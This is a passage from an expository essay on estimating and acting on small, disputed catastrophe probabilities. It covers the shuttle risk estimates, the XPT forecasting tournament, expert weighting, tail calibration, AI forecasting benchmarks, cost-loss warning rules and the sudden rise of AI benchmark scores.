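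NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The chance of losing at least two in that many flights is 39% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, and about 1 in a million if the risk is 1 in 100,000.

The flights before the Challenger disaster could not have settled the disagreement. All twenty-four had returned safely, but there was a 79% chance of that even if the engineers were right. The managers' figure therefore depended almost entirely on their reasons for thinking the shuttle safe. Suppose someone had been 99.9% confident that those reasons were sound, and thought the risk was 1 in 100 if they were not. By the formula, their estimate would have been 1 in 50,000 per flight, which is still far too low. At 90% confidence in the reasons, it would have been about 1 in 1,000.

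The same assumptions show how quickly one disaster can discredit a calculation. Losing a shuttle on the twenty-fifth flight was almost 800 times as probable under the engineers' figure as under the managers'. After the loss, the person who had been 99.9% sure that the managers' reasoning was sound would put the chance that it was unsound at 44%, and the risk of losing the next flight at about 1 in 230.

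Feynman thought that the managers' estimate of the shuttle's risk had little engineering behind it, and suggested that they might have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success. The shuttle may therefore be better evidence of overconfidence than of a hidden flaw in a careful calculation. But readers of a safety estimate often cannot tell these apart, so the allowance for error has to cover both.

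### Guessing the last term

The obvious objection to the formula is that P(X|not A) is itself a guess. Nobody knows how dangerous the collider would be if the physicists were wrong, so the 1% in the example is arbitrary, yet it determines the answer. Someone could use the same method to make any activity look dangerous.

For example, suppose that manufacturers introduce ten thousand new household products a year. Each has a safety assessment with a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and a critic says that there is a 1% chance of human extinction if it is. Every product then carries a 1-in-100,000 risk of ending humanity, and together they carry a risk of about 10% a year. This result is absurd because the critic's 1% is far too high. A flawed safety argument can still have a true conclusion, and there is no reason to expect a product such as a toaster to cause extinction. P(X|not A) should be the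 probability that a sensible person would give to the disaster if they had never seen the safety argument.

Past experience can sometimes supply the missing number. For the shuttle, Feynman cited a range safety officer who had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. The officer lowered this rate to about 1 in 100 because engineers had since fixed the causes of some early failures and the shuttle received special care. Anyone who doubted the managers' argument could therefore have used earlier rockets as a reference class and reached a good estimate.

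New technologies may have no such class, but the record can still rule out the highest values for the risk of catastrophe when a safety argument fails. If 500 comparable arguments had turned out to be unsound and none had ended in catastrophe, the rule of three would put an upper bound of 0.6% on that risk. The difficulty is deciding which cases are comparable.

Where no record helps, a range is more honest than a single number:

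| Chance that the argument is unsound | Total if the risk is then 1% | Total if the risk is then 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500 million |
| 0.001% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion |

All the totals in the table start from the same calculated risk of 1 in a billion. The table doesn't establish which total is right, but it shows that the calculated figure is believable only in or near the bottom right corner. So the objection does not justify relying on the original estimate. Leaving out the second term means guessing that it is zero, which is harder to defend than most other guesses.

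The formula also applies to alarming arguments. Suppose a model of a new danger, such as loss of control of AI, gives a 30% chance of catastrophe. If the model has a 20% chance of being sound, and the risk without it is 0.1%, the overall risk is about 6%. Someone who never allows for model error will trust figures like NASA's 1 in 100,000, but allowing for it only in reassuring calculations will lead to overestimates of risk.

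## Whether accuracy on rare events can be measured

A forecaster who gives a 0.1% probability to disasters that have a 1% chance of happening is wrong by a factor of ten, and several hundred questions may not be enough to reveal the error. Researchers have proposed ways to judge such forecasters without waiting for disasters, but applying the results to an event that has never happened depends on a further assumption in each case.

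### The number of questions a test needs

Suppose a tournament asks 300 independent questions about 300 different disasters. If each disaster has a 1% chance, the probability that none of them happens is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If each has a 0.1% chance, it is 0.999^300, or about 74%. A tournament without any disasters is about 15 times as likely if the chance is 0.1% as it is if the chance is 1%. But that result hardly distinguishes 0.1% from 0.01%, which would produce it 97% of the time.

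The Brier score barely registers the error. Saying p when the true probability is q costs (p − q)² on average, so saying 0.1% when the truth is 1% costs 0.009², or about 0.00008. Saying 60% when the truth is 70% costs 0.01, over 120 times as much. The logarithmic score is more sensitive. Its average cost for the same tenfold error is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≈ 0.014

which is about two thirds of what it charges for saying 60% instead of 70%.

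A forecaster who says 0.1% when the true chance is 1% scores worse than one who says 1% only on the questions where the disaster happens, so the comparison depends heavily on luck. A tournament of 300 such questions has a 20% chance of producing one disaster or none, and in either case the forecaster who said 0.1% gets the better Brier and logarithmic scores. The tournament would need about 2,000 questions for the expected gap between their Brier scores to reach twice its standard error, and about 1,100 for their logarithmic scores. The Good Judgment Project asked a little over 500 questions in four years, and most were not about rare events. Telling 0.01% from 0.1% would take about ten times as many questions as telling 0.1% from 1%.

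### Questions that share a cause

These figures assume that the questions are independent. Suppose instead that the 300 questions fall into 30 groups of ten, each about the consequences of one possible war, so that all ten events in a group happen together or not at all. The probability of a tournament without disasters is then 0.99^30, or 74%, if each event has a true chance of 1%, and 97% if the chance is 0.1%. Such a tournament is therefore only 1.3 times as likely under the lower figure as under the higher one, compared with 15 times when the questions are independent.

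Much weaker dependence has a similar effect. By the formula for the effective number of judges, 300 questions with a correlation of 0.03 between every pair provide about as much information as 30 independent questions.

Catastrophes are especially likely to share causes. The XPT had forecasters estimate the chance that world crop production would fall by at least 70% within three years. Bridget Williams, who summarised the answers with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that participants widely agreed nuclear war was the most likely cause. A tournament that scores forecasts of both nuclear war and crop failure therefore partly scores the same event twice. If a nuclear war occurred, forecasters who had overestimated every risk would look very skilled.

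### How the XPT worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. They answered questions from a set of 172, some due to be resolved within two years and others as late as 2100. Participants first made their own forecasts and gave their reasons. The organisers then put them in teams to discuss the questions and agree on a team forecast. Each team also wrote up the strongest case for its median, the cases for higher and lower figures, and the main points of disagreement.

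Karger told 80,000 Hours that a catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. These were the median estimates for all causes combined:

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

The experts' figure for catastrophe was about twice the superforecasters', but their figure for extinction was six times as high. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough estimate of the chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction, which is about 30% for the experts and about 11% for the superforecasters. So the groups disagreed about how well humanity would recover from a catastrophe as well as about how likely one was.

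Participants also estimated when humanity would become extinct. The superforecasters' median was the year 15,000 and the experts' was 6261. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the superforecasters' 1% chance of extinction by 2100 would imply a median date of about 7400, and the experts' 6% would imply about 2900. Both groups therefore seem to have expected the danger to fall after this century, a view that the teams debated. The college graduates in the public survey gave the year 2500 but expected only 9 billion more births, which would take about seventy years at the current birth rate. Such checks can expose confused answers immediately, but they cannot show which of two coherent answers is right.

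### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose average score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

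Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Combining forecasts helped, but there was only weak evidence that even the median forecasts beat the no-change rule, and none that they beat the trend rule.

The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities, or about improbable events that did not happen. This is a good reason to doubt that the simple rules would help forecast disasters.

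The forecasters underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, but superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

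### What the missing correlation means

The institute also compared participants' accuracy on these 38 questions with their estimates of risk by 2100. More accurate forecasters did not tend to give higher or lower estimates. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

In this tournament the superforecasters did not have a better record than the experts, and giving more weight to accurate participants would not have changed the combined estimate much. This weakens a common argument for the superforecasters' lower figures, that people with better records deserve more trust.

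The result does not show that forecasting skill is useless for long-range questions. The correlation is between short-run accuracy and the *size* of people's long-run estimates, because nobody yet knows how accurate those estimates are. Suppose skill carries over perfectly and the true risk is near the middle of everyone's answers. The best forecasters would be close to the truth, the worst would be too high as often as too low, and the correlation would still be zero. Checking whether the most accurate forecasters agree more closely with one another would be more informative.

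The test was also weak. Suppose the real correlation between skill and risk estimates is 0.3, but luck accounts for 70% of the variation in scores, which are based on only 38 questions. The expected correlation in the data is then 0.3 × √0.3, or 0.16. Even with all 169 participants, the margin of error would be about ±0.15, so the study would miss the relationship almost half the time. The participants were also all fairly good forecasters, and a narrow range of skill makes any relationship harder to detect.

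More questions resolve in 2030, which will reduce the role of luck but may not settle the dispute about long-run risk. In a later project on AI, Karger's team looked for short-run questions that would bring worried and unworried forecasters closer together. The best one was expected to narrow the 25-point gap between them by about one percentage point.

### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

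Roger Cooke, whose work on pooling distributions came up earlier, developed a way to test experts before using their forecasts. It is usually called the classical model, and it works like this:

1. The researcher writes perhaps ten or twenty test questions about quantities in the experts' field. The researcher knows the true values, or soon will, but the experts do not.
2. For each test question and each real question, every expert gives three values, with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance that the truth is lower.
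3. The three values divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. The researcher calculates how likely a perfectly calibrated expert would be to miss those shares by at least as much as this expert did. That probability is the expert's calibration score.
4. The researcher also gives each expert an information score, which is higher when the expert's distributions are more concentrated.
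5. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores. Experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight.
6. The researcher averages the experts' distributions for the real question using these weights.

For step 3, let N be the number of test questions, s the share of true values that fell in a given range, and p the share that should have fallen there. The researcher adds up s × ln(s/p) over the four ranges, multiplies the total by 2N, and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

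Suppose there are twenty test questions. One expert's true values fall in the four ranges 1, 8, 10 and 1 times, very close to the ideal of 1, 9, 9 and 1. This gives a statistic of 0.2 and a calibration score of 0.97. Another expert's fall 5 times in each range, so this expert's 90% intervals contained the truth only half the time. This gives a statistic of 20.4 and a score of about 0.0001. The second expert will have almost no influence, even if their intervals are far narrower.

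These are the performance weights that beat equal weighting on the 49 panels described earlier. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 more recent studies. The weights beat equal weighting in 32 of them when the researchers used the same test questions to set the weights and to score them, but that test is too easy. When they set the weights with 80% of the test questions and scored them on the rest, the weights still did better in 26.

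The advantage came from narrower distributions. Equal weighting was better calibrated on the held-out questions. Accepting worse calibration for narrower distributions may be reasonable for an engineer who needs a useful estimate of a typical value, but it is worrying for tail risk, where the main danger is a distribution that is too narrow.

To use the method for an unprecedented event, a researcher must assume that the experts who do best on the test questions also understand that event best. This is reasonable for a volcano, because the test questions can cover earlier eruptions. For nuclear war, the questions can cover missile tests and past crises, but an expert who knows those answers may be little better at judging what a frightened leader would do. Twenty questions are also too few to test the far tail. A perfectly calibrated expert would expect only one of the twenty true values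 to fall above the 95% points, so the test provides almost no evidence about where that expert should put the 99.9% point.

### Predicting other people's forecasts

In reciprocal scoring, forecasters earn rewards for predicting what other forecasters will say. The organisers randomly divide people with good forecasting records into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The organisers can score the teams within days, even on a question about 2100. The XPT used reciprocal scoring for forecasts beyond 2030.

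In their 2022 plan for such tournaments, Karger and colleagues argue that the method can reward honest effort. If one team expects the other to study the question carefully and give its best estimate, it can predict that estimate most reliably by doing the same. But this is only one possible equilibrium. Two teams that both answer 1% without reading anything would also get perfect scores, so the organisers need rules that prevent collusion and discourage lazy guessing.

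Karger and colleagues call reciprocal scoring a "silver-standard" measure and recommend checking it against real outcomes. For questions that will take years to resolve, they would ask forecasters for both their own forecast and a prediction of the other team's. Accuracy on the two tasks has been highly correlated, at least on short-run questions.

XPT participants who predicted others' views best gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Their estimates may be more accurate, but a simpler explanation is that people often assume others think as they do, so anyone with a typical view will find the group easier to predict. The superforecasters' advantage also came from predicting other superforecasters, and they were no better than the experts at predicting the experts.

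Applying these scores to an unprecedented event requires assuming that the forecasters' shared view is close to the truth. In September 1962, Kent's staff could probably have predicted one another's views on missiles in Cuba very well. McCone's own forecast would have been a poor guide to what they thought.

### Calibration in the tail

Weather forecasters have a different advantage, which is that dangerous weather keeps coming back. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, test whether forecasts are reliable above a chosen threshold, such as a wind speed of 25 metres per second. Tail calibration has two conditions:

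1. Winds must pass the threshold as often as the forecasts said they would, on average.
2. When winds do pass it, their speeds must be distributed as the forecasts implied.

For the second condition, let F(x) be the forecast probability that the wind will be no stronger than x, and let t be the threshold. The forecast for winds that pass the threshold is then

F_t(x) = (F(x) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

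Suppose a forecast gives a 10% chance of winds above 25 metres per second and a 2% chance of winds above 30. It implies that 20% of the winds above 25 will also exceed 30. If half of them do over many such forecasts, the forecasts may be right about how often storms come, but they badly underestimate how severe the storms are.

A forecaster can meet the usual standard of calibration and still be poorly calibrated on extreme events, because ordinary days greatly outnumber storms. Wessel and colleagues tried three kinds of model for British wind speeds, from simple formulas to neural networks, and none was well calibrated for extreme winds. Penalising errors in the tail during training made forecasts of extreme winds more reliable but made forecasts of ordinary winds worse.

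The first condition also prevents an unfair test. An examiner who looked only at days with storms would give the best marks to someone who predicted a storm every day. Investigators who ask only who foresaw a disaster make the same mistake.

Researchers could apply both conditions to wars, at least roughly. Clauset's 24 large wars provide some evidence about whether a model predicts the sizes of such wars accurately. None of them was a nuclear exchange, so there is no data for applying the second condition to nuclear war. A forecaster has to assume that the pattern among known wars also holds for larger ones, even though nuclear weapons would kill people much faster and in different ways.

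### Large question sets and AI forecasters

Writing and checking thousands of questions by hand is slow, so some researchers have given the work to AI systems. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues began with 2,500 news articles and company forecasts. Language models with web access turned these into 14,073 questions, and other models removed the vague, trivial and duplicate ones, leaving 1,499 about the last months of 2025. In January 2026, AI systems looked up the answers.

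AI systems also made the forecasts. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.149. About 29% of the events happened, so someone who gave that base rate every time would have scored 0.207.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compares AI systems with people. Its benchmark releases 1,000 questions every two weeks, all about the future, so no model can have learned the answers in training. In 2024 the superforecasters' median clearly beat the best AI system, but that gap has since largely closed. *The copier line*, an analysis of later ForecastBench results, finds them more consistent with a tie than with a clear AI lead. It also finds that 437 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price they had been shown, so most would have done better by copying it.

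AI forecasters can in principle supply the thousands of answers needed to test small probabilities, but the existing question sets are a poor test. Only a small fraction of the questions that Bosse and colleagues generated drew forecasts below 2% or above 98%. Many of the questions also shared causes, with 121 about diplomacy over the war in Gaza and 61 about oversight of Iran's nuclear programme. ForecastBench includes questions with deadlines up to ten years away, but it scores answers to unresolved market questions against the previous day's crowd forecast, which also rewards agreement with the crowd.

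Mistakes in recording outcomes also make accuracy on rare events harder to measure. An expert who checked 100 of the questions found four errors, including one event that the system had wrongly recorded as having happened. If a researcher asked 10,000 questions about events with a 0.1% chance, and the system wrongly recorded 1% of them as having happened, the results would include about 10 real events and 100 false ones. A correct forecast of 0.1% would then look about ten times too low.

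Careful checking of the reported events can fix this problem. It took the expert an average of 13 minutes per question, so checking all 110 events would take about 24 hours. A large set of independent questions about rare but recurring events, such as a strong earthquake in a particular region or the failure of a particular bank, could then test whether an AI system's 0.1% forecasts are roughly right. This would test small probabilities much better than any human tournament has.

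Applying the result to an unprecedented event would still require assuming that the same skill applies. An AI system could do well on the earthquake and bank questions by finding the right base rate and adjusting it slightly, but there is no base rate for a first nuclear war between major powers.

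## When a small or disputed probability justifies a warning

Officials sometimes have to act on a probability that nobody can test. The decision to warn depends on the forecast probability of a disaster, the harm the disaster would do, and the expense and disruption of precautions. Two people who agree that the chance of war is 2% can therefore reasonably disagree about whether to evacuate an embassy.

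Warnings also need a different test from forecasts, because a successful warning may prevent the event. In June 2020 the American health official Anthony Fauci warned that Covid-19 infections could reach 100,000 a day. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) argue in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that nobody should score this as a prediction, since Fauci was describing what could happen if people did nothing.

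### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that a precaution costs C and completely prevents a loss L, and that the probability of the disaster is p. Taking the precaution costs C whatever happens. Doing nothing costs pL on average. The precaution is therefore cheaper on average when

pL > C, or equivalently p > C/L

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this rule to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, answering the boy's call costs $60. If a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, ignoring a real wolf costs $600. The threshold is 60/600, or 10%, so an honest boy should call for help even when he is almost 90% sure there is no wolf. Up to nine in ten of his warnings could then be false, yet the villagers in the fable stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

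The threshold rises if the precaution only partly works. If the villagers can save only half the sheep, they should act only once the probability reaches 20%. The rule also assumes good forecasts, and *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) describes C/L as the best threshold when forecasts are perfectly calibrated. If events that an agency rates at 1% actually happen 5% of the time, someone with a threshold of 3% will wrongly do nothing.

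### A probability known only within a factor of 100

Suppose that a disaster would cost $10 billion, and that half of a government's advisers put its probability at 0.01% while the rest put it at 1%. The government may not need to settle the dispute:

| Cost of the precaution | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 0.005% | Worth taking on either estimate |
| $10 million | 0.1% | Worth taking if the higher estimate has more than about a 9% chance of being right |
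| $200 million | 2% | Not worth taking on either estimate |

The middle row uses the average of the two estimates, weighted by how likely each is to be right. With equal weights the average is about 0.5%, five times the threshold. A government that used the geometric mean, 0.1%, would wrongly think the decision was a toss-up.

Collecting more information is often one of the easiest precautions, as with the reconnaissance flights McCone requested in 1962. But waiting for it can increase the harm. Taleb and his co-authors criticise the "delay fallacy", the idea that people should put off a decision because they will know more later. If an epidemic doubles every three days, waiting two weeks multiplies the number of cases by about 25.

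### When the largest losses dominate the average

The L in the rule is the average loss across all the forms a disaster could take, which may be far larger than the typical loss. Suppose that 90% of disasters cost $1 billion, 9% cost $10 billion and 1% cost $1 trillion. The average is $11.8 billion, and the worst 1% of cases account for 85% of it. For a precaution that costs $10 million and works against all of them, the threshold is 0.085%. Someone whose records included no trillion-dollar disaster would calculate a threshold of 0.55%, more than six times too high.

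More data may not solve the problem. Taleb and his co-authors consider a heavy-tailed quantity whose largest 20% of cases make up 80% of the total. It would take about 100 trillion observations to estimate its average as reliably as 30 observations do for a bell curve. They put pandemic deaths in an even more extreme class, where the mathematical average is infinite. Taken literally, that would make C/L zero and justify any precaution at any probability, so the rule would no longer help set priorities. The true average is finite, as with war deaths, but any estimate of it depends heavily on the probability the forecaster gives to the very largest outcomes.

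### The dispute between Taleb and Tetlock

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo conclude that governments should reduce their exposure to catastrophic events instead of relying on single-number forecasts. They were responding to the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, who had warned early in the Covid-19 pandemic against making decisions without reliable data.

The case for warning about a small or disputed probability is strongest for dangers that multiply. Suppose an outbreak begins with 100 cases and grows continuously for 60 days, at a rate equally likely to be 5% or 10% a day. It reaches about 2,000 cases at 5% and 40,000 at 10%. A forecaster who uses the middle rate, 7.5%, will predict about 9,000, but the average of the two outcomes is about 21,000. Uncertainty about the growth rate therefore raises the expected harm and is a reason to act sooner. The Dutch similarly design their dykes for extreme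 sea levels rather than average ones.

The same paper repeats Taleb's objection to yes-or-no forecasts and dismisses forecasting tournaments as a "masquerade". In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply that the tournaments were never meant to measure tails, and that the organisers chose events that seemed between 10% and 90% likely.

Their main argument is that every precaution implicitly assumes a probability. If a government spends $10 million to prevent one $10 billion disaster but refuses to spend the same on another of the same size, it treats the first as more than 0.1% likely and the second as less. Without some way to dismiss improbable scenarios, anyone who could imagine a catastrophe could block any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider.

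Tetlock and his co-authors describe the disagreement in terms of two rates. The hit rate is the share of real threats that lead to a warning, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Lowering the threshold for a warning raises both. They give these illustrative figures, based roughly on tournament results:

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate, superforecasters | False-alarm rate, regular forecasters |
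|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

On this view, forecasting research lowers the false-alarm rate at any given hit rate, while Taleb's approach accepts more false alarms to miss fewer disasters. The two are compatible, but the last row gives Taleb some support because someone who must catch 99% of threats will get false alarms in nearly all harmless cases, even with the better forecasters.

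Both sides admit weaknesses. Tetlock and his co-authors expect the benefits of their methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and say that nobody has tested at what point the methods stop helping. Taleb and his co-authors know of no alarm system suited to extremely heavy tails. They also accept that some claims of risk are frivolous, so they limit their precautionary rule to systemic dangers that multiply. This limit helps, but deciding whether an unfamiliar technology poses such a danger still requires a judgment of probability.

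Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, added that a modest error in an event's probability can mean a large error in its size. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to a war with more than a million deaths, and the correct probability is 2%. With the exponent that Clauset found for large wars, the death toll with a 1% chance of being exceeded is 3.7 million rather than one million.

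They also asked whether refining the estimated chance of a South China Sea conflict from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference. By the cost-loss rule, it matters only for precautions that cost between 15% and 17% of the loss they prevent, and there may be none. Tetlock and his co-authors had used a much larger correction as their example, a US president raising the estimated chance of a 2020 pandemic from 1% to 10% after intelligence briefings in autumn 2019. That change would justify every precaution that costs between 1% and 10% of the loss it prevents.

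Tetlock and his co-authors are right that nobody can set priorities without probabilities, but a better probability does not correct a badly underestimated loss, as Taleb and his co-authors point out. Reducing exposure is the safer choice when the precaution is cheap and harmless, as with stockpiling masks. It is much less clearly the safer choice when the precaution could itself be disastrous, as with the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States justified partly as a precaution against weapons that Iraq turned out not to have.

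### Why eleven warnings in twelve can be false

Suppose that an event has a 1% chance of happening in each case, and that a warning system has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. In 10,000 cases, the results would on average be:

| | Event happens | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| No warning | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

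Only 90 of the 1,080 warnings, or one in twelve, are right. Raising the hit rate to 99% would barely change this, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would make almost half of the warnings right.

A system that is usually wrong can still be worth obeying. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a paper on forecasting extreme rain, measures the cost of following a forecast by adding the cost of every precaution taken to the losses from every event missed. For the 10,000 cases above, with the cost of one precaution as the unit, the totals are:

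| Policy | Loss is 100 times the cost | Loss is 10 times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Always act | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Act on every warning | 2,080 | 1,180 |

In the first column, following the warnings saves almost 80%. In the second, people would do better to ignore the system, because their threshold is 10% and the chance of the event after a warning is only 8.3%. Without a warning, the chance is 0.11%, so anyone with a threshold below that should always take the precaution. This system is useful only to people whose thresholds lie between 0.11% and 8.3%.

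### Warning fatigue

These totals assume that people keep responding after repeated false alarms, but Roulston and Smith also modelled what happens when some people stop. In their simplest model, every forecast probability is equally common, and the share of people who obey warnings equals the threshold w at which the agency issues them. The losses prevented are then proportional to w(1 − w²), which is greatest when w is about 58%, even if the precaution costs almost nothing. At the time, the UK Met Office issued early warnings of severe weather at a threshold of 60%.

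This does not justify a 58% threshold for a rare catastrophe, since forecasters may never give it a probability that high before it happens. When Roulston and Smith assumed that confident forecasts were rare and the public was very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduced average costs by less than 5%. They also note that researchers know little about how compliance changes with false alarms in practice.

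Experiments suggest that people respond better to a warning when it includes the probability. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided whether to salt a town's roads after receiving advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly affect compliance, but adding a probability to the forecast improved both compliance and the quality of decisions.

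Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, had 240 students play 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss. Students saw the probability of the loss, a recommendation, both or neither. Recommendations worked better when the best choice was the one students would have made without a forecast. When a different choice was best, probabilities worked better, partly because false alarms did more damage to trust in recommendations given without a probability. Giving both captured most of the benefits. But the average chance of a loss was 50%, so the experiment did not test how people respond to warnings about a 1% risk.

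*False Alarms and Near Misses* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing note from University College London, advises that one false alarm will usually not make people less likely to respond to later warnings if they understand why it happened. Repeated false alarms are more of a problem, though explanations from agencies can make people more willing to accept them.

### Reasonable worst-case planning in the UK

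The UK's National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment, describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each danger. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of a risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes. Planners score the scenario's likelihood and impact separately, each from 1 to 5. An official document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) explains that using such a scenario for every risk prevents planners from comparing the best case for one with the worst case for another.

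The register partly answers Kent's objection to worst-case estimates, because it shows readers how likely each scenario is. For example, the guide puts the chance of a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen at 5–25% and rates its impact as catastrophic, assuming up to half the population falls ill. It also advises preparing for consequences that many disasters share, such as power cuts, which reduces the need to predict which disaster will come.

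Excluding extreme outcomes removes the part of a heavy-tailed distribution that may account for most of the expected loss. A poorly chosen scenario can also make a danger look much smaller than it is. Professional Security's *Pandemic risk report* says that Lord Arbuthnot, who chaired a House of Lords inquiry into risk planning, said in 2021 that the government had been advised to expect up to 100 deaths from a coronavirus pandemic. By then more than 140,000 people had died.

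The likelihood scores are hard to compare and interpret. They cover five years for accidents and natural hazards but only two for malicious acts, so 5–25% means roughly 1–6% a year for a pandemic and 3–13% a year for a cyber attack. Everything below 0.2% gets the lowest score, whether the chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. The guide also labels 5–25% "High", while Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes the same range for a cyber attack as "highly unlikely".

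Assessing scenarios separately can also obscure the links between them. A later Lords committee, according to The National's *UK national emergency planning 'out of date, underfunded and untested'* (2026), found that the UK was unprepared for emergencies that trigger one another, such as a cyber attack that causes a power cut and then food shortages. The register does include eight linked scenarios. The committee also urged ministers to be less "squeamish" about describing threats, citing evidence that candid information would reassure the public.

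### Reporting probability, confidence and consequence separately

A leader who reads only that a disaster is "unlikely" cannot apply the cost-loss rule. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) found that US intelligence agencies do not typically assess the consequences of a threat for the United States or the country's vulnerabilities. Leaders making nuclear decisions have often relied on a worst-case or most-likely scenario, but the study recommends considering a wide range of outcomes.

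A short report could keep the different judgments apart, as in this invented example about a possible war:

| Item | Report to the decision-maker |
|---|---|
| Probability | About 0.5% in the next 12 months, or 1 in 200 |
| Confidence | Low, because half the analysts say 0.01% and half say 1% |
| Main assumption | The opponent expects a strong military response |
| Consequence | Most likely about 10,000 deaths, with a 1-in-100 chance of more than 10 million if war begins |
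| Evidence that would raise the estimate | Field hospitals near the border, or new limits on travel |

A warning should state confidence separately from probability because confidence affects what to do next. Two estimates of 0.5% justify the same immediate precautions if the consequences are the same. But if one is based on a long record and the other reflects a dispute between two theories, new evidence could change the second much more, so a government has more reason to pay for research on it.

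Leaders can then decide which precautions to take at each probability. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) recommend separating judgments of probability from judgments of value, partly because politicians blame agencies for missed threats after one failure and for false alarms after the next. If leaders record their thresholds in advance, a later inquiry can check whether analysts put the probability too low or leaders set the threshold too high.

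## Forecasting sudden gains in AI capability

Researchers can check many forecasts about AI within a year or two, which is impossible for forecasts about nuclear war. The forecasts checked since 2022 include large errors in both directions. Forecasters gave low odds to test scores that AI systems soon reached, while several well-known predictions of rapid change have not come true by the predicted dates.

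A capability jump is a gain in what AI systems can do that is large compared with the earlier trend. Progress speeds up or takes one large step, so extrapolating from earlier years gives too low an estimate. Fast progress that follows a steady trend is not a jump. If ability doubles every year, each doubling is large, but someone who had plotted the earlier ones would expect it. A jump may also be expected, if forecasters saw its cause coming, and steady progress can surprise people who never plotted the trend.

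### How steady progress makes scores rise suddenly

Researchers usually measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks scored by the percentage solved. In a simple model, the score s depends on the gap between the system's ability a and the tasks' difficulty d:

ln(s/(1 − s)) = a − d

This gives an S-shaped logistic curve. The gap is −2.2 at a score of 10% and +2.2 at a score of 90%, so ability has to rise by 4.4 units to get from one to the other. Suppose that ability rises by exactly one unit every three months, starting from a score of 1%:

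| Months | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 21 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1% | 3% | 7% | 17% | 36% | 60% | 80% | 92% | 97% |

The score takes about 13 months to rise from 10% to 90%, although the rate of progress is constant. A forecaster who drew a straight line through the first six months of scores would predict 22% for month 21, when the actual score is 92%. A straight line through the log-odds of those scores would give the right answer. Scores on real benchmarks rise more slowly if the tasks vary a lot in difficulty.

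At the top of the curve the benchmark is saturated, with scores too close to 100% to register further gains. Researchers then write a harder test, whose scores are not comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* illustrates the difficulty this causes. Someone looking at speech-recognition scores in 2013 might have estimated the scores for 2015, but could not have foreseen that reading comprehension would take off after 2016.

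An earlier dispute over "emergent abilities" concerned the same problem. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) listed tasks that small models could not do and larger ones could, and argued that nobody could have predicted this from the small models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the scoring often created the effect. If a problem has ten steps and a model gets credit only when all ten are right, raising its accuracy on each step from 60% to 80% lifts its score from 0.6% to 11%, and raising it to 99% lifts the score to 90%.

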